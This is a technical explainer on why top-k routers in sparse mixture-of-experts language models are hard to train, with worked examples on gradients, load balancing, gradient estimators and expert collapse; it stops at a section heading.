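# Why top-k routing in sparse mixture-of-experts models is hard to train

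## How a top-k router works and where its training can fail

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each input passes through only a few of them. A small learned function called the router (many papers call it the gate) chooses the experts for each input. The largest of these models are language models built on the Transformer, the standard architecture for text. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, which are the experts.

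Engineers use this design to add parameters with little extra computation per token. In an ordinary "dense" network, every parameter is used to process every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation. In a sparse model, engineers can add experts while the number that process each token stays the same. Only the router's small amount of computation grows. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) raised the number of experts per layer from 2 to 256 at fixed computation per token, and test loss improved with every doubling. The largest model had 14.7 billion parameters, against 223 million in the dense baseline. The 64-expert model reached in 60,000 training steps the quality that the dense model reached in 450,000. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) places the point of diminishing gains in those experiments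 at about 256 experts.

### One token through the layer

Let $x$ be the vector of one token as it arrives at the layer, and let $N$ be the number of experts. The router is usually a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by $x$ gives $N$ router scores, or logits:

$$h(x) = Wx$$

The score $h_i(x)$ is high when the token's vector points in roughly the same direction as row $i$. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. That set, written $T(x)$, is the token's route through the layer. A softmax then turns the selected scores into positive gate weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs $E_i(x)$ in those proportions:

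$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} e^{h_j(x)}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The layer never computes $E_i(x)$ for an expert outside the route, which is where the saving comes from.

If a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and a token's router scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, the router sends the token to experts 1 and 2, with gate weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Expert 3 contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.1 below expert 2's.

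Designs differ in how they normalise the scores. Fedus and colleagues' Switch Transformer applies the softmax to all $N$ scores before selection and doesn't rescale the selected weights, so they sum to less than 1. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and then rescales the selected values. Softmax and sigmoid both preserve the order of the scores, so the choice between them doesn't change which experts are selected for given scores, but it does affect what the router can learn.

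Qwen3-30B-A3B is a typical modern configuration. Qwen (2025), the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, built it with 48 layers, each with 128 experts, of which 8 process any given token. Each layer therefore has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of experts for a token. The Qwen model card for a later version lists 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active per token. A configuration file for a model of the same shape on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives token vectors of 2,048 numbers and experts with an inner width of 768. An expert of that size, with the usual three weight matrices, has about 4.7 million parameters. Together, the experts hold about 29 billion parameters, nearly the whole model, and the 48 routers hold about 12.6 million, or 0.04 percent. Qwen reports that its sparse base models perform about as well as its dense ones while using a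 fifth as many active parameters.

### How gradient descent trains the router

Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient unmodified. Adam, which is more common for language models, scales each parameter's step using running averages of its recent gradients. Both are first-order methods, which use only gradients and don't test whether routing a token differently would have lowered the loss.

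Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, needs every operation between a parameter and the loss to have a useful slope, and selecting experts does not have one. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional computation in neural networks* that picking the highest-scoring item has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the scores doesn't change the pick unless one score overtakes another. A top-k router still learns because the gate weights of the selected experts vary smoothly with their scores. Researchers who also want a gradient for the selection itself use a gradient estimator, a rule that supplies an approximate gradient where the true one is zero, undefined or takes too much computation to calculate.

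### From soft mixtures to top-1 routing

In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained 4 or 8 very simple experts and a router to tell four vowels apart. These mixtures were not sparse, so every expert ran on every input and received a gradient. They reached the same error as ordinary networks in about half as many passes through the data. In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of effectively zero, though the task may not have needed more. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced the sparse version in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), placing layers of experts inside recurrent language models, the main kind before the Transformer. They added random noise to each expert's router score, in an amount learned for that expert, kept the top $k$ scores, and set the rest to minus infinity so that the softmax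 gave those experts a weight of exactly zero. Their largest model had 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters.

Shazeer and colleagues also conjectured that $k$ had to exceed 1, since a router would need to compare at least two experts to learn. Their formula applies the softmax after selection, so with $k = 1$ the selected expert always has a gate weight of exactly 1, whatever its score, and the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. The Switch Transformer applied the softmax before selection, so its single gate weight still depended on the scores, and training with $k = 1$ worked. Fedus and colleagues compared top-1 with top-2 routing in models with 128 experts, after 100,000 steps and under three limits on how many tokens an expert could accept. Top-1 routing had the better loss under the two tighter limits and top-2 routing was slightly ahead under the loosest, with gaps of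 about 0.01 throughout, and the top-1 models ran faster. A router can therefore learn without comparing two experts' outputs on the same token, though it may still lack information it could use. Later designs have mostly gone back to larger values of $k$.

### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and described it as self-reinforcing: the favoured experts get more training, improve faster, and so receive still more tokens. The end state is expert collapse, in which some experts receive too few tokens or contribute too little to be useful. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because engineers spread the experts over many processors and the layer cannot finish until the busiest one does. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert accepts from each batch, and tokens over the cap skip the layer.

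Load balancing is any method that spreads tokens across experts. The most common form adds a second loss to the prediction loss. Shazeer and colleagues used two such terms, one to even out the experts' total gate weight and another for their token counts, since an expert can collect a large total weight from only a few tokens. Fedus and colleagues merged them into one:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

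Here $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the mean probability the router's softmax gives expert $i$ over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss. When the experts are used evenly, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, and $N \sum_i f_i P_i$ is 1. If one of four experts takes 70 percent of the tokens and the others take 10 percent each, and the mean probabilities match these shares, the value is 2.08. The token share is a count and has no gradient, but the mean probability does, so the loss pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to its token share. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main loss.

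*OLMoE* (2024), the report on a fully open model, compares training runs with and without the load-balancing loss. The run with it had lower training and validation loss after only a few billion tokens. The report still calls removing the load-balancing loss an important direction for research, because it forces the model to use all experts about equally, whether or not that suits the text.

The balancing loss has another drawback. Its gradient acts on the same router weights as the gradient of the prediction loss, and it carries no information about prediction. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes a way to balance without it, and DeepSeek (2024) used the method for DeepSeek-V3. Each expert has a bias $b_i$ that counts during selection and nowhere else. With $s_i(x)$ for the sigmoid of the router score:

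$$T(x) = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } s_i(x) + b_i, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{s_i(x)}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} s_j(x)}$$

After every training step, a rule separate from gradient descent lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. DeepSeek set that amount to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens and to zero for the last 500 billion. It also kept a very weak balancing loss (weight 0.0001) to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

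DeepSeek tested the bias method against balancing losses on models of 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters, and the bias method did better on most benchmarks at both sizes. In the larger model it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In another DeepSeek experiment, most of the bias method's advantage seemed to come from balancing over more text, rather than from avoiding the extra gradient that a balancing loss adds. In models with a billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with a balancing loss computed on each sequence, and 2.253 with either the bias method or a balancing loss computed over the whole batch. At three billion parameters, it was 2.085 with the per-sequence loss and 2.080 with the other two. It makes sense to use some experts heavily for a sequence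 made up entirely of computer code, and a rule that evens out every sequence works against that.

*Demons in the Detail* (2025) supports this reading. In its experiments, balancing over the global batch (all the text in one training step) worked better than balancing over the small portion on each processor, at several model sizes, and the experts specialised more by subject. The bias method also did much better when it counted loads globally. Qwen3 uses the global-batch loss. Loss-based and bias-based balancing both remain in use. *Function Over Form* (2026) compares the local loss, the global loss and the bias method on models with 128 experts and $k = 8$, and the 7.5-billion-parameter model in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) balances with a bias.

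| Model | Routed experts per layer | k | Gate weights | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent models of 2017 | 4 to 131,072 | 4 in the single-level models | softmax over selected experts, with noise | two losses |
| Switch Transformer (2021) | 2 to 2,048 | 1 | softmax over all experts | one loss, strength 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 256, plus 1 that every token uses | 8 | sigmoid, rescaled after selection | bias, plus a very weak loss |
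| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 128 | 8 | softmax, rescaled after selection | global-batch loss |

### Three separate difficulties

Load balancing corrects how many tokens each expert gets, but it doesn't show which expert would have processed a given token best. That lack of information is central to the first difficulty, the missing gradient. In the four-expert example, the router chose expert 2 over expert 3, which had a score of 0.9. Expert 3 might have produced the better output, but the layer never computed that output, so the loss cannot reflect it. Raising expert 3's score from 0.9 to 0.95 would not change the layer's output. Expert 3's parameters also get no update from this token.

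Abrupt changes of route are another problem. If expert 3's score rises to 1.01, expert 2 drops out of the sum and expert 3 enters with a gate weight of about 0.27. The output jumps by an amount that depends on how much the two experts differ. Every training step slightly shifts the router's weights and the token vectors, so some tokens near such a boundary will cross it. Changes during training in the experts assigned to the same input are called routing fluctuation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues wrote of "theoretically scary discontinuities" that had caused no trouble in practice, but four years later Fedus and colleagues, including Shazeer, listed hard switching as a possible source of instability. Low-precision arithmetic can worsen the instability, and one remedy for that is the router z-loss, which penalizes large router scores.

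The remaining difficulty is that training depends on the router's random initial weights, which determine which experts get the first tokens of each kind. Those experts then improve on those tokens, and the early assignment can become fixed before any other expert has been tried enough. A missing gradient makes this worse, because training gets no signal that an unselected expert has become useful. It is not the only cause, however, since most experts in the vowel experiments of Jacobs and colleagues ended up with no weight even though every expert received a gradient on every input. A fuller gradient also would not remove the jumps in the output, because the selection itself causes them.

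### Four meanings of "reliable"

We can derive from the formulas that the router's gradient is incomplete, but we need experiments to find out whether this harms training and whether it makes the finished model less reliable. The answer to the second question also depends on what "reliable" means.

Training is reliable in the most basic sense if it finishes, with the loss falling or recovering after a spike, and engineers don't have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. DeepSeek reports that it had no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes during the whole training of DeepSeek-V3. Training is reliable in a second sense if runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce models of similar quality, which one successful run cannot show. The runs need not end with the same routes, because experts are interchangeable at the start and any of them could take on a given role.

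Reliability can also mean that the model uses its experts, which is the easiest property to measure. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* measures it with the maximum violation, which is the busiest expert's load in excess of an even share, divided by that share. A value of zero is perfect balance, and 5.96 means the busiest expert in the worst-balanced layer receives almost seven times its even share.

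Finally, the routes should be good, meaning that the selected experts give a lower loss on a token than other sets of $k$ experts in the same layer would. Using the experts evenly doesn't guarantee this, since a router that assigned tokens in strict rotation, regardless of their content, would balance the load perfectly. Testing a route requires running experts that the router didn't select and comparing the losses, which is the computation that top-k routing is meant to avoid.

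## Theory: which gradient the router receives and which is missing

### The gradient within a fixed route

Backpropagation treats each token's route as fixed, so the scores can change the loss only through the gate weights of the selected experts. With a softmax over the selected scores, an expert's gate weight rises with its own score and falls as the other selected scores rise:

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial h_j} = g_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j)$$

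Here $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the experts' outputs and adding up over the route gives $\partial y/\partial h_j = g_j(E_j(x) - y)$, and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\;\nabla_y L \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in T(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

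*Router Drift Control* (2026) and *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both derive this formula. The vector $\nabla_y L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If moving the output towards expert $j$'s output would lower the loss, the dot product is negative and gradient descent raises expert $j$'s score. Because $y$ is the gate-weighted average of the selected experts' outputs, the gradients with respect to their scores always sum to zero. The prediction loss can therefore shift weight among the selected experts but not to an expert outside the route.

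The zero applies only to one token at one layer. Row $j$ of the router matrix $W$ receives the gradient above multiplied by the token's vector $x$, and all tokens share the same rows. Other tokens that select expert $j$ will move row $j$, which also changes the expert's score for this token, most strongly if the tokens' vectors are similar. *Router Drift Control* notes that an expert's own parameters also get gradients from other tokens. But no token provides a comparison between the route it took and one it didn't take. Yoon and colleagues, who also measured misrouting in finished models, call this a "counterfactual blind spot" and stress that it results from the intended sparse computation, not from a bug.

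### An example with four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and one token's router scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. For simplicity, let the experts output the scalars 1, 0, 2 and 5, respectively. The target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error.

The router selects experts 1 and 2 with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer outputs 0.73 and the loss is about 9.1. The slope of the loss at that output is 0.73 − 5 = −4.27. Expert 1's score gets a gradient of 0.73 × (−4.27) × (1 − 0.73), or about −0.84, and expert 2's gets +0.84. Gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second. As long as the router selects these two experts, changing their scores cannot raise the output above 1, so the loss cannot fall below 8.

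Expert 4 outputs exactly the target and gets no gradient. Swapping it in for expert 2, with every score left as it is, would cut the loss to about 5.5. With these scores, the router has in fact chosen the worst of the six possible routes:

| Experts in the route | Layer output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (selected) | 0.73 | 9.11 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.76 | 9.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.18 | 7.29 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.67 | 5.54 |
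| 2 and 4 | 1.77 | 5.21 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.43 | 1.24 |

The router can still find better experts indirectly, by elimination. If gradient descent adjusted these four scores on this token alone, expert 2's score would keep falling until it dropped below 0.5, and expert 3 would take its place. The router would choose expert 3 only because it was next in the ranking, since the layer would not compute its output or give it a gradient until then. This process is slow when the replacements have much lower scores, because the gradient on expert 2's score shrinks along with its gate weight.

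### How normalisation changes the gradient

When the softmax comes before selection, as in the Switch Transformer, the output is the sum of $\pi_i E_i(x)$ over the route, where $\pi_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the softmax over all $N$ scores. Now every score affects the output, because every score is in the softmax's denominator. A selected expert's gradient has the same form as before, with $\pi_j$ in place of $g_j$. For an unselected expert it is

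$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = -\,\pi_j\;\nabla_y L \cdot y$$

This gradient is no longer zero, but it does not include expert $j$'s output. In the example, the four softmax shares are 0.56, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11, and the layer outputs 0.56. Expert 4's score gets a gradient of about +0.28, and would get the same gradient if expert 4's output were −100. Gradient descent therefore lowers the score of the only expert with the right answer. A larger output would reduce the loss, and lowering the unselected scores increases the output by giving the selected experts more weight.

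With $k = 1$, normalising after selection makes $E_j(x) - y$ zero, so the router cannot learn from the prediction loss. If the softmax comes first, the gradient for the selected expert's score is $\pi_j(1 - \pi_j)\,\nabla_y L \cdot E_j(x)$. Gradient descent then raises the score when scaling up the expert's output would lower the loss, without comparing that output with any other expert's.

With DeepSeek-V3's rescaled sigmoid values $s_j$, the router again gets no gradient for unselected experts. For a selected expert, the gradient is the first formula multiplied by $1 - s_j$, so it is almost zero when $s_j$ is close to 1, even if the expert's output is poor.

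### Jumps and kinks

If expert 3's score in the example rises to 0.99, the router still selects experts 1 and 2, and the output is still 0.73. At 1.01, expert 3 replaces expert 2, the output jumps to 1.27, and the loss drops from 9.11 to 6.95. The gradient on expert 3's score is zero just before the jump. In general, when two experts tie for the last of the k places, the output jumps by the gate weight either would receive times the difference between their outputs.

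One could object that the undefined gradient at ties matters little, because exact ties almost never occur and engineers successfully train networks with many points where the gradient is undefined. The usual example is ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope changes abruptly at zero.

But a tiny change of input near a ReLU's kink makes only a tiny change of output, while top-k routing can make the output jump. A ReLU unit that is off also passes no gradient, so ordinary networks share part of the missing-gradient problem. When the unit switches on, though, its contribution grows from zero, whereas expert 3 enters with 27 percent of the weight.

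The difference also matters for the average loss, which training is meant to reduce. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A top-1 router sends those below a threshold $b$ to expert A, which always has a loss of 1, and the rest to expert B, which always has a loss of 0. The average loss is $b$, so lowering the threshold lowers it at a rate of 1. Yet for any single input that isn't exactly at $b$, a small enough shift of the threshold changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, and averaging over more inputs still gives zero. ReLU doesn't have this problem because its output is continuous and its slope is bounded, which makes the average of the gradients equal to the gradient of the average.

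In *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Rastegar (2026) proves a general form of this result for top-1 routing with squared error. When a stretch of the boundary between two experts' regions moves, the average loss changes in proportion to the difference between the two experts' errors along that stretch and to the density of inputs there. A moving boundary changes the expert for every input it passes over, so it can affect the average loss even though individual ties are rare.

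Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how much of the input space lies near a boundary, although the boundaries themselves have no volume. Within a large ball of radius $R$, the share of space within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a tie between $n + 1$ experts shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/R)^n$, so nearly all of the sensitive region surrounds ties between just two. They also proved that an input moved by random noise will eventually cross a boundary, and that it will first cross at a two-expert tie. Once the noise's typical size equals the distance to the nearest boundary, the probability that the input has crossed one is at least 32 percent. They modeled the noise as a pure random walk in the input, which is simpler than how token vectors drift during training.

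In a small image classifier with 32 experts and $k = 4$, Tran Huu and colleagues moved an input across a boundary in ever smaller steps, and the change in output did not shrink to zero. They had picked an input with a large jump, so the test shows that jumps exist in a trained network, but not how large they usually are. They removed the jumps by also using experts whose scores fall just below the cutoff, with weights that taper to zero. In a small language model, this lowered test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.6, even though they phased out the smoothing before training ended. Some of that gain may come from the extra experts that each token used early in training.

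Information about unselected experts is also missing when scores are not tied. In the example, expert 4 scored 0.4, well below the 1.0 it needed to be selected, yet the layer had a much better route available.

### Splitting the gradient in two

Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, write the layer's output as a sum over every possible set $S$ of $k$ experts. Each term is the output $y_S$ that the set would produce, multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for the set with the top scores and 0 for all others. Differentiating the sum with respect to a score gives two terms:

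$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i} = \underbrace{\sum_S \mathbf{1}[S = T(x)]\,\frac{\partial y_S}{\partial h_i}}_{\text{weighting}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_S y_S\,\frac{\partial\, \mathbf{1}[S = T(x)]}{\partial h_i}}_{\text{selection}}$$

The router's scores affect both the gate weights and which experts run. Ordinary training keeps the gradient term for the first effect, the weighting term, but drops the selection term, which accounts for the second.

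It is easy to overstate what that omission means. Away from a tie the indicator doesn't change, so the selection term is exactly zero, and backpropagation computes the correct slope of this token's loss. The trouble is that the slope describes only an infinitely small change of the scores, within which the route stays the same. To get a selection term that is useful for every token, researchers change the objective. They let the router choose its route at random, with a probability $p(S)$ that depends on the scores, and minimise the expected loss:

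$$J = \sum_S p(S)\,L(y_S), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_S p(S)\,\nabla L(y_S) + \sum_S L(y_S)\,\nabla p(S)$$

The second sum is now a smooth selection term. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (Gong, Sun and Li, 2026) draws the experts one at a time, without replacement, with probabilities from the softmax. In the four-expert example, this picks experts 1 and 2 about 40 percent of the time, and a route that includes expert 4 about 30 percent of the time. The routes with expert 4 have an average loss of 5.0, and those without it 8.5. The selection term gives expert 4's score a gradient of about −0.8, where ordinary training gave it zero, so gradient descent raises the score.

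Computing that sum exactly requires running every possible route. This is feasible with six routes but not with the trillion or more in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so training has to use an estimate.

### REINFORCE: unbiased but noisy

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, estimates the selection term from a single sampled route. Because $\nabla p(S) = p(S)\,\nabla \log p(S)$, the selection term is the average of $L(y_S)\,\nabla \log p(S)$ over routes drawn from $p$. The layer can therefore draw one route, run only its $k$ experts, and use that product as the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, so over many draws it averages to the true selection term.

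The update from any single draw can be far off. Every loss in the example is positive, so each update makes the sampled route less likely, even the excellent route through experts 3 and 4. The updates point in the right direction only on average, because bad routes get a larger push than good ones. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the loss, which leaves the average update unchanged. With $b$ set to the expected loss of about 7.4, drawing experts 1 and 4 makes that route more likely, while drawing experts 1 and 2 makes that route less likely. Gong and colleagues use the average loss of the other examples in the batch as the baseline. This still leaves noise from the tokens, because a hard token can have an above-average loss under any route.

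Depth makes the noise worse, because a model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers makes 48 choices for each token, and the same final loss is used to score all of them. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) adds that REINFORCE does not use the gradient of the rest of the network, and cites earlier work in which estimators of this type did poorly on mixture-of-experts models.

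Gong and colleagues multiply the REINFORCE part by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and keep the weighting part whole. They prove that after $T$ training steps the average squared size of the gradient of $J$ is at most

$$\frac{C + 2\lambda^2\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}} + 3(1-\lambda)^2 R^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the REINFORCE part, $R$ bounds its true size, and $C$ does not depend on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0, only the weighting part remains, and the second term of the bound never shrinks, however long training lasts. If $\lambda$ is 1, that term disappears but the noise is at its largest. Small values of $\lambda$ tended to work best in their experiments. The theorem covers one routing layer and assumes that a minimum gap always separates the lowest selected score from the highest unselected one, which rules out the near-ties where routes change. It also guarantees only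 a point where the gradient is close to zero, and such a point can still have poor routes.

A synthetic test in the same paper isolates the selection problem. The experts were fixed vectors, the correct three for each input were known, and only the router had to learn. As the number of candidates rose from 64 to 512, five standard training methods became much less accurate, on average, at finding the best expert. Expert collapse and load balancing cannot explain this drop, because the experts did not learn and there was no balancing loss. However, all the methods had the same 10,000 training examples at every size, so part of the drop may come from training a larger router on no more data.

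### Straight-through: less noisy but biased

A straight-through estimator uses the hard choice to compute the output, but backpropagates as if the choice were a smooth operation. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the simplest version, which treats the top-k step as the identity during backpropagation, so that gradients reach the routing weights of all experts. These gradients include the unselected experts' outputs. They are less noisy than REINFORCE estimates because they use the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which gives the slope in every direction the output could move.

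The bias comes from using that slope to predict a large change. In the example, replacing expert 2 with expert 4 moves the output from 0.73 to 1.67. The slope predicts that the loss will fall by 4.0, which is close to the actual fall of 3.6. But if the target were 1 instead of 5, the slope would predict a fall of 0.25 for the same swap, while the loss would rise by 0.19 because expert 4 would overshoot. The estimator would then push the router towards the wrong expert.

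Liu and colleagues point out that the usual straight-through formula also needs every expert's output for every token, which removes the computational saving that sparse models are meant to provide. Their estimator, SparseMixer, avoids this by comparing the selected expert's output with zero instead of with the other experts' outputs. It measures the slope halfway between the selected output and zero, which is more accurate than measuring it at one end.

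Their derivation also helps to explain why ordinary training works as well as it does. For a top-1 router that applies the softmax first and samples its expert, the gradient that ordinary training keeps is, on average, also a first-order approximation of the one it drops. So to the extent that the loss is close to linear between zero and the expert's output, leaving out the selection term roughly halves the router's gradient without changing its direction. The argument depends on sampling, because a router that always takes the top expert never runs the others, and its average gradient contains no information about them.

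Zhao and colleagues combine both ideas in ProbMoE, which samples a set of exactly $k$ experts, computes each expert's exact probability of being in the set, and backpropagates through those probabilities instead of the hard choice. Computing the probabilities takes a number of steps proportional to $Nk$ and doesn't require listing all the sets. The resulting gradient still only approximates the gradient of the expected loss, though ProbMoE did well against other routers in the paper's own tests.

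### How much data the jumps cost

Statistical theory separates two explanations for why hard routing might be difficult. A model with jumps might need more data to pin down, or it might be learnable from the same data but hard for gradient descent to find. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, address the first with an oracle inequality, which compares a fitted model with the best model of the same type. The expected squared error of the fitted model is at most three times that of the best one, plus an estimation error that shrinks as data accumulates. For a dense mixture, in which all experts run on every input, the estimation error is of the order

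$$\frac{N d_E + d_W}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d_E$ is the number of parameters per expert, $d_W$ the number in the router, and $n$ the number of training examples.

Top-k routing adds a further term. Two routers with almost identical parameters can send an input near a tie to different experts, so similar parameters no longer guarantee similar outputs. Ghosh and colleagues account for this by counting the distinct patterns of choices the router could make on the training inputs. For a router made of linear scores and a softmax, the choice depends only on which of each pair of scores is larger, so the number of patterns is small. The added term is then of the same order as the router's own term $d_W/n$. In a layer shaped like those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router has about 262,000 parameters and the experts about 600 million, so by this accounting the routing boundaries add little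 to the amount of data the layer needs.

Some such limit on the router is necessary. In a counterexample with two experts that always output 1 and −1, the first expert's gate weight is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\theta^2\sin(x/\theta)$. This weight changes smoothly with the parameter $\theta$, but as $\theta$ shrinks, the weight crosses one half more often as $x$ varies, so the top-1 output flips between 1 and −1 arbitrarily fast. No amount of data brings the worst-case error below one half. The dense mixture with the same gate weights remains learnable because its oscillations get smaller as they get faster.

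Sparsity doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, either. Ghosh and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $N d_E/n$ for linear experts, because each expert is used on some inputs and has to be learned.

These results assume a procedure that finds the best-fitting model. Gradient descent with an incomplete gradient may not find it, so if top-k routers are hard to train, the second explanation looks more likely than the first. The paper's experiments, which use four experts and synthetic data, are consistent with this. Across 12 configurations, error fell on average as $n^{-1.00}$ for dense mixtures and $n^{-0.83}$ for top-2 routing. Several top-2 runs were slower than the theory predicts, which the paper attributes to imperfect optimisation and the difficulty of fitting the exponents.

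A mixture-of-experts model can predict accurately even when the data barely determine its router weights. *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for data generated by a top-k mixture. When the fitted model has the true number of experts, the errors in its predictions and parameters both shrink roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. When it has too many experts, and enough of them run on each input, its predictions still improve at that rate, but its parameters do not. If two fitted experts together approximate one true expert, the error in their router weights shrinks only as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data instead of 4 times.

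### What a soft router preserves

Engineers can avoid the jumps during training by running every expert and weighting them with a softmax whose scores are divided by a temperature $\tau$, which is gradually lowered. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the top expert. Every expert gets a gradient during this process, but this requires dense computation. The method is useful only if a model that performs well with soft routing also performs well with hard routing.

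Rastegar shows that this depends on both the temperature and how many inputs lie near a tie. With two experts and $\tau = 0.1$, a score gap of 1 gives the lower-scoring expert a weight of 0.00005, which is nearly hard routing. A gap of 0.05 gives it a weight of 0.38. If the probability of a gap smaller than $t$ is at most proportional to $t^\alpha$, then the difference between the soft and hard losses is at most proportional to $\tau^\alpha$. For well-behaved boundaries $\alpha$ is 1, so halving the temperature halves the bound. Under the same condition, and with parameters confined to a bounded region, the best soft models approach a best hard model as the temperature falls.

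The theorem covers top-1 routing with squared error and no load balancing. It concerns where the minimum lies and does not show that training will reach it. Rastegar proves that a soft router at low temperature has no bad local minima, only saddle points that gradient descent can escape, but the proof assumes that the hard-routing problem already has this property.

Lowering the temperature also brings back the trade-off between bias and noise. With two experts, the gradient on the scores is proportional to $g_1 g_2/\tau$, which is negligible unless the two scores are within about $\tau$ of each other. As the temperature falls, fewer tokens have a non-negligible gradient through the choice of expert, but those gradients are larger. The average gradient approaches the boundary effect that hard routing leaves out, but a batch may contain few or none of the tokens that contribute to it.

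The condition on near-ties is also hardest to satisfy at the start of training, when the router's small random weights leave nearly all tokens close to a tie. Dividing all the weights by 100 divides every score gap by 100, which is equivalent to raising the temperature a hundredfold. A soft version of a new router therefore blends the experts almost evenly, while a hard version already sends each token to a few specific experts.

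## Theory: why a poor starting point can persist

A hard router's first, random sorting of tokens does lasting harm only if training fails to revise it.

### The self-reinforcing loop

Suppose all the experts start out about equally bad, and the router's random weights send more tokens to expert A than to expert B. An expert's parameters change only when it processes tokens, so A learns faster. *BRANCH-MoE* (2026) proves that, with a fixed router, the less often an expert runs, the more training steps it needs to make the same progress.

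A's updates are also less noisy. An expert's gradient averages over only its own tokens, so its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of those tokens, as *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) points out. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an evenly loaded expert processes one sixteenth of the tokens in each batch. An expert with half that share has twice the gradient variance.

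The router then learns to favor the better expert. If a token is routed to A and B, and A's output is more helpful, gradient descent raises A's score and lowers B's. Because tokens share the router's weights, A's score also rises for similar tokens that A has never processed. A then receives more tokens and therefore more training, which widens its lead. Once a token is no longer routed to B, it stops training B, and the router cannot learn from that token whether B has improved.

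The same loop also produces useful specialists. If A is better at computer code and B at prose, the router sends each more of those tokens, and both improve. Collapse happens when A's advantage on some tokens extends to most of the others.

The loop can start only if the experts differ. In Rastegar's example with two linear experts, the output doesn't depend on the router if the experts are identical, so the router gets no gradient until small random differences appear. *Why Routers Freeze*, by Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara, finds that hard selection amplifies such differences. It analyses layers of infinite width with a fixed number of experts. Under a parameter scaling that kept training stable, soft routing left the experts statistically identical, and they never specialised. Top-k routing broke the symmetry because even tiny random differences in score determine which experts run. The arbitrary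 early choices that can trap a router therefore also help its experts become different.

### A model with a tipping point

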